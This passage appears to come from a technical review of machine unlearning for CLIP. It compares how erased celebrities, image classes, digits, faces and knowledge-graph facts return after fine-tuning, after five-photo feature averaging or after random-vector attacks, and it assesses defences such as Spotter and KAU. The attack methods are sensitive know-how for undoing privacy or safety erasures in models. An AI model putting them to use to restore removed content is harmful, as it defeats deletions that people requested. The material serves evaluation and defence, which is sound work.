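In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an image encoder processes the picture and a language model then writes the answer. In the retraining study mentioned earlier, Lin and colleagues (a different group from the one behind ICED) used 500 photos of each of ten celebrities and erased three of the celebrities: Alex Ferguson, Chris Christie and George Osborne. They then fine-tuned the erased models on some of the photos of those three.

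The table shows how often each model named the three people correctly in test photos. The original model did so 77.3% of the time.

| Method | What it changes | After erasure | After 1% of the photos | After 10% | After 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLUG | One layer | 4.3% | 87.0% | 96.7% | 97.0% |
| RAZOR | Parts of the image encoder | 6.0% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| HFRU | Image encoder | 0.3% | 15.7% | 8.0% | 96.7% |
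| HFRU-SFT | Image encoder | 0.3% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 82.0% |
| MMUnlearner | Selected weights | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 45.3% |
| UNDIAL | All weights | 0.3% | 14.7% | 19.3% | 96.3% |
| Gradient ascent | All weights | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 31.7% |

RAZOR, like SLUG, makes a few quick edits to the parts of the model that matter most for the people to be forgotten. HFRU-SFT trains the image encoder on wrong names, and HFRU then adds reinforcement learning that rewards sensible answers without the forgotten name. MMUnlearner selects weights by their Fisher information, and UNDIAL trains the model to give the forgotten names a lower probability.

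Restricting the erasure to the image encoder didn't by itself make it durable. Fine-tuning on a dozen photos almost completely reversed RAZOR's erasure but had little effect on HFRU-SFT's. Erased concepts returned fastest with SLUG and RAZOR, the two methods that make the smallest edits. Gradient ascent destroyed the model's ability to name anyone, including the seven celebrities it was meant to keep, which is the only reason its erasure looks durable.

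Some of the recovery must be new learning from the original model's answers, because SLUG ended up naming the three people more often than the original model did. But new learning alone probably can't explain SLUG's jump to 87.0%, since the HFRU-SFT model learned almost nothing from the same share of photos. Either SLUG had left much of the knowledge in place, or HFRU-SFT had damaged the encoder so much that it learned slowly. The study has no clean model for comparison, so its results don't show which.

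When fine-tuned on more photos, the models also became worse at naming the other celebrities. After training on 25% of the photos, the HFRU model named 47.0% of the others correctly, down from 99.1%. Most of the training answers named one of the three forgotten people, so the model may have learned to give those names more often for any face.

The SLUG result is the most relevant to CLIP, because Cai and colleagues designed the method for CLIP and used it there first. It suggests that a one-layer edit may be easy to reverse, though it comes from a different layer and model. The HFRU results are harder to apply to CLIP. If the retraining also changed the language model, the language model could have learned to name the encoder's altered vectors without the encoder regaining its old features. In CLIP, a new classifier could do the same.

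### Names that return after training on unrelated pictures

Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned the erased models on PACS, a set of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches unrelated to the ten celebrities. They conclude that this mainly harms recognition of the retained names and doesn't restore the forgotten ones. Their full results support this conclusion for most methods, but include clear exceptions. The table shows how often the models named people correctly before and after training on 200 PACS pictures.

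| Method | Forgotten people, before | Forgotten people, after | Other celebrities, before | Other celebrities, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | 0.3% | 27.3% | 2.7% | 97.1% |
| RMU, with a reworded question | 2.0% | 77.7% | 4.1% | 94.7% |
| SLUG | 4.3% | 11.3% | 21.3% | 50.3% |
| HFRU | 0.3% | 0.3% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

After unlearning with UNDIAL or with RMU, which scrambles the model's internal activations for the forgotten people, the model could name almost nobody. Fine-tuning on two hundred unrelated pictures restored its ability to name people, including many of those it was supposed to forget. The pictures could not have taught the model who forgotten people such as Alex Ferguson are, so the knowledge must have survived the erasure. This recovery is stronger evidence of that than the recovery after fine-tuning on celebrity photos, although it occurred with fewer methods.

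With UNDIAL, the model's ability to name the forgotten people returned only temporarily. After fine-tuning on 1,000 PACS pictures, it again named only 0.3% of them, and its accuracy on the other people had fallen to 25.3%.

After training on 200 pictures, HFRU still kept the three people hidden without losing the others. The result was less clear with yes-or-no questions. When asked whether a photo showed the person who was in it, the HFRU model answered yes for 4.0% of the forgotten people's photos before this training and 52.3% afterwards. The increase might reflect recognition or a growing tendency to answer yes, and the test would need questions with wrong names to distinguish the two.

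This exact failure would not occur in CLIP, which has no question-answering ability for erasure to suppress. But the PACS experiment is the closest equivalent to a developer fine-tuning an erased CLIP on product photos, and it suggests testing whether recognition of forgotten concepts recovers along with recognition of retained ones.

### Recovering a class from five photos

In image classifiers, the attack from *Unlearning's Blind Spots* that succeeded where ordinary fine-tuning mostly failed involves no training. It averages the features of five photos of the forgotten class, rescales the average to length one, and mixes it into the classifier's weights for that class:

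$$w_{\text{new}} = \alpha\, w_{\text{average}} + (1-\alpha)\, w_{\text{erased}}$$

This attack would be easy on CLIP. Someone could average the embeddings of five dog photos and use the result as a query instead of the text embedding of "dog". Re-indexing would not prevent this if the erased encoder still placed dog photos close together.

*Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) repeated the attack and added one that needs no photos. The new attack generates random feature vectors and uses the classifier's last layer to sort them into the retained classes. It then relabels the vectors with the least confident predictions as the forgotten class and retrains the layer.

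The table compares both attacks on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18 with one class erased. The first column of figures and the last two come from Dehghani and colleagues, who averaged over all ten classes.

| Method | Before the attack | Five photos, *Unlearning's Blind Spots* | Five photos, Dehghani and colleagues | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 0.0% | 58.7% | 10.5% | 32.7% |
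| DELETE | 0.0% | 83.8% | 75.9% | 95.2% |
| SalUn | 8.4% | 95.3% | 44.4% | 80.9% |
| Random labels | 12.8% | 64.1% | 41.5% | 71.6% |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | not tested | 1.4% | 33.2% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0% | not tested | 1.8% | 23.1% |

Both attacks made the retrained model recognise some photos of the class, although it was never trained on that class. Using the previous section's formula, the random-vector attack produces a return of 62 points for DELETE, 40 for SalUn, about zero for SCRUB and −10 for NegGrad+. On CIFAR-10, DELETE and SalUn therefore left traces of the class that the retrained model lacks.

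The mixing weight $\alpha$ may explain much of the gap between the two results for the retrained model with five photos, 58.7% and 10.5%. In *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, the retrained model's score fell from 58.7% at $\alpha = 1$ to 27.4% at 0.8 and 2.2% at 0.6. DELETE scored at least 27 points higher than the retrained model at all three settings, so the conclusion that DELETE leaves recoverable structure doesn't depend on the exact weight.

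Random vectors may recover a forgotten class because the retrained layer learns a rule like "none of the above". Dehghani and colleagues found that photos of the forgotten class get lower confidence scores than photos of retained classes, which could make such a rule possible. The rule works on CIFAR-10 because the forgotten class is the only thing there that fits no other label. In a photo collection indexed with CLIP, it would pick out thousands of other unfamiliar things along with the dogs. The five-photo attack is more relevant to CLIP because it uses what dogs have in common.

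### Other classes, networks and faces

The ranking of erasure methods changes with the data. On CIFAR-100, the return under the random-vector attack was 27 points for SCRUB and −11 for SalUn, almost the reverse of the CIFAR-10 results. Probe results for SalUn also differed greatly between the two datasets.

Dehghani and colleagues report that some methods also allowed substantial recovery in two transformer networks, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, and that recovery exceeded the retrained reference for a subset of methods. ViT-B/16 is closer than ResNet-18 to the image encoders in common versions of CLIP. For one erased class of TinyImageNet, a set of small photos in 200 classes, some methods resisted the attack on ViT-B/16 while others allowed substantial recovery.

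Their main score exaggerates the differences because it is the largest excess over the retrained model in any single class. On CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning on retained photos has a positive score, even though its average accuracy after the attack (32.0%) is slightly below the retrained model's (32.7%).

*Unlearning's Blind Spots* reports the most useful result for private people, from a test in which 500 people were erased from a face-recognition network. Given five photos of each person, a network retrained without those people recognised 78.9% of their photos, because it had learned from other faces how to tell faces apart. A high score for an erased CLIP in such a test would therefore be weak evidence that the erasure had failed. A network erased with DELETE scored only 25.5%, but its accuracy on the retained people had also fallen from 99.2% to 86.8%.

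### Generators that relearn digits and faces

In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) compared relearning in image generators with a model trained only on the retained data. They erased the digit 1 from a generator of handwritten digits and male faces from a generator of portraits. Both were variational autoencoders, which compress pictures into vectors and can turn random vectors into new pictures. After 50 training steps on 20 pictures of the erased class, they generated 128 pictures and measured how much the share of that class had changed.

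On digits, the erased models changed 0 to 0.32 times as much as the retrained model. On faces, they changed 1.33 to 1.53 times as much. The published ratios fit whole numbers of pictures. On digits, the count would have changed by 111 pictures for the retrained model and by 0 to 35 for the erased models. On faces, it would have changed by 70 for the retrained model and by 93 to 107 for the erased models.

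The erased face generators therefore relearned men's faces faster than the retrained model, which had never seen any, learned them. General knowledge of faces doesn't explain this, because the retrained model had gained that knowledge from women's faces. The difference is too large to come only from the random choice of 128 pictures, but each figure comes from one training run, and another run might give a different ratio.

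The zero on digits came from gradient ascent, which had left the generator unable to draw recognisable digits. UNO, which discourages the training gradients for retained and forgotten pictures from pointing in the same direction, kept picture quality close to the original and still relearned the digit 1 slowly. This success didn't carry over to faces, where the UNO model changed 1.36 times as much as the retrained model. Tests of CLIP erasure that use only simple pictures, such as those in CIFAR-10, could be misleading in the same way.

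These generators work without text, so they can't show whether a broken link between images and words would return. Diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion are closer to CLIP because they connect images with text. Dehghani and colleagues cite earlier work in which concepts erased from diffusion models returned after fine-tuning, even on unrelated prompts.

### How training on other facts can undo an erasure

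A study of knowledge graphs describes a mechanism that might also apply to CLIP. A knowledge graph stores facts such as "Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw". In one common type of model, each person, place and relation has a vector, and this fact counts as true if the vector for "Marie Curie" plus the vector for "born in" is close to the vector for "Warsaw".

In *When Forgotten Facts Return*, Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026) deleted facts from such models and continued training them on other true facts. To delete Curie's birthplace, for example, a method might move Warsaw's vector, which would also weaken the model's link between Warsaw and Poland. Later training on the fact that Warsaw is in Poland would move the vector back and restore Curie's birthplace, even though no training example mentioned it.

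Some recovery is legitimate, because a model may be able to infer a deleted fact from the remaining ones. Fazel and colleagues therefore gave a retrained model the same continued training and subtracted its gain, as in the formula for return. They call the difference leakage. In one of their tests, a model whose facts were deleted with GraphDPO initially ranked those facts almost as low as the retrained model did. During continued training, its gain exceeded the retrained model's by about as much as the deletion had removed.

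The same thing could happen in CLIP, since dogs and cats share most of the encoder's weights. If erasing dogs worsens the match between cat photos and their captions, fine-tuning on cats may repair that match and the one for dogs. But the effect would be much harder to predict than in a knowledge graph, because a photo in CLIP passes through the entire image encoder, while a fact in a knowledge graph depends on only three vectors.

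In language models, the form of the fine-tuning data can matter more than its subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* uses a model that had learned about 200 invented authors and then forgotten ten of them. Fine-tuning on questions about other authors' full names brought back the forgotten names more readily than fine-tuning on different questions about the forgotten authors. When the unlearning method was SCRUB, the full-name questions restored the forgotten names completely. Fazel and colleagues note that a model retrained without the forgotten authors recovered none of their names after this kind of fine-tuning.

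Many CLIP users write captions in a fixed form, such as "a photo of a cat". If caption form affects relearning in CLIP as it does in language models, fine-tuning on such captions might restore an erased concept in the same form, such as "a photo of a dog", sooner than fine-tuning on more varied captions would. Any relearning test that uses captions should include this comparison, which takes little compute.

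### Defences that prepare for later training

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* proposes rewriting the forget set in many sentence forms before the erasure, and reports that this suppresses relearning and speeds up forgetting. Someone erasing dogs from CLIP could likewise vary the captions. This would protect against relearning the concept through the wording, but not against an attack that uses photos.

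Spotter, the defence in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, targets the photos. One part of its loss teaches the model to spread the forgotten class's probability over the other classes. If the original gives a photo 70% for "dog", 20% for "cat" and 10% for "horse", the targets become 67% for "cat" and 33% for "horse". Another part trains the model in the same way on slightly altered photos, to protect classes that resemble the forgotten one. The part that defends against relearning lowers the average similarity between forgotten photos:

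$$L_{\text{spread}} = \underset{i \neq j}{\text{mean}}\; \text{sim}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $x_i$ is the feature vector of forgotten photo $i$. If these vectors no longer point in a common direction, their average is of little use to an attacker. The table shows the five-photo attack's accuracy on the forgotten classes.

| Data and network | Retrained model | Spotter |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 58.7% | 0.2% |
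| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 44.6% | 3.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-S | 14.0% | 5.5% |
| Faces | 78.9% | 7.1% |

Spotter ends up far below the retrained model in three of the four rows. By the standard of a clean reference model, this is over-erasure, but the paper rejects that standard for safety purposes. Its test is whether somebody can quickly restore the class, so a model that resists this better than a clean one counts as a success. That test might suit a website that wants to hide violent pictures. For a private person, however, a network that is unusually bad at recognising one face could reveal that somebody asked for a deletion.

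The spreading loss can also reach its minimum without spreading the photos out, because for vectors of length one it is lowest whenever they add up to zero. If half of the dog photos pointed in one direction and half in the opposite direction, the loss would be at its minimum even though the photos formed two tight clusters. An attacker who averaged each cluster separately would find the dogs. The paper tested averages of up to 100 randomly chosen photos, but not an attack that looks for clusters first or one that retrains the encoder.

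Spotter is the only one of these defences tested on CLIP. Applied to the CLIP-ViT-B/32 image encoder, it reduced zero-shot accuracy on ten ImageNet classes from 54.2% to 0.0%, while accuracy on the other classes fell only from 55.8% to 55.0%. The paper reports no relearning test for this model. One would be valuable because the spreading loss directly affects the similarity between two photos of the erased concept, and therefore photo-to-photo search.

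Fazel and colleagues instead try to predict what later training will undo. Their method, KAU, estimates how the model's vectors will move during that training and requires a fact to stay forgotten both before and after the predicted move. In a simplified linear model, the share of an edit that survives in a given direction is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\lambda + \sigma},$$

where $\lambda$ measures how strongly that direction affects the new training facts, and $\sigma$ gets smaller as training gets longer. With $\sigma = 1$, an edit survives to only 10% where $\lambda = 9$, but to 80% where $\lambda = 0.25$. KAU therefore prefers edits that the new facts hardly notice.

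KAU reduced the leakage of the strongest existing method by 46% to 63% on one knowledge graph and by 50% to 82% on another, but some facts still returned beyond the retrained model's level. Fazel and colleagues also adapted defences from other kinds of network, including some that simulate later training during erasure and some that confine the edit to certain directions. None reduced leakage to the retrained model's level, and those they added to an existing deletion method left most of that method's leakage.

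In CLIP, removing only features that are absent from later training data can leave the erasure incomplete. Suppose 0.20 of a dog photo's similarity to the dog text comes from features that cats share, such as fur, and 0.10 from features that only dogs have. If the earlier layers stay fixed, plain gradient descent on photos of cats and pizzas would not reverse an edit to the linear last layer that removes only the 0.10, because those photos don't contain the dog-only features. But the dog photo would still score 0.20. Removing the rest would make the erasure more complete, but later training on cats could then reverse it.

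### Recovery by type of model

| Model | Further training or attack | Recovery | Control | Relevance to CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, Lin and colleagues | About a dozen photos of the forgotten people | 0% to 87% named correctly in the methods listed above | None, and the original model wrote the answers | Moderate: SLUG also edits CLIP, but a language model gives the answers |
| Chat model, Lin and colleagues | 200 unrelated pictures | Little for most methods, up to 78% for RMU | None, but the pictures could not teach the names | High as a design, since developers may fine-tune CLIP on unrelated data |
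| Image classifiers, *Unlearning's Blind Spots* | Average of five photos | 84% for DELETE and 95% for SalUn on CIFAR-10 | Retrained model, 59% | High: the same average can serve as a search query |
| Image classifiers, Dehghani and colleagues | Last layer retrained on random vectors | 23% to 96% on CIFAR-10 | Retrained model, 33% | Limited: the attack may depend on having one missing class |
| Image generators, Mandal and Gottwald | 20 pictures of the erased class | 0 to 0.32 times the control on digits, 1.33 to 1.53 times on faces | Retrained model, one run | Low: no text encoder |
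| Language model, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* | Questions in the same form about other authors | Complete after SCRUB | Retrained model, no recovery | Moderate: many CLIP captions share a fixed form |
| Knowledge graphs, Fazel and colleagues | Other true facts | Beyond the control, and reduced but not eliminated by KAU | Retrained model with the same further training | Moderate: CLIP's concepts share weights, but in a less predictable way |
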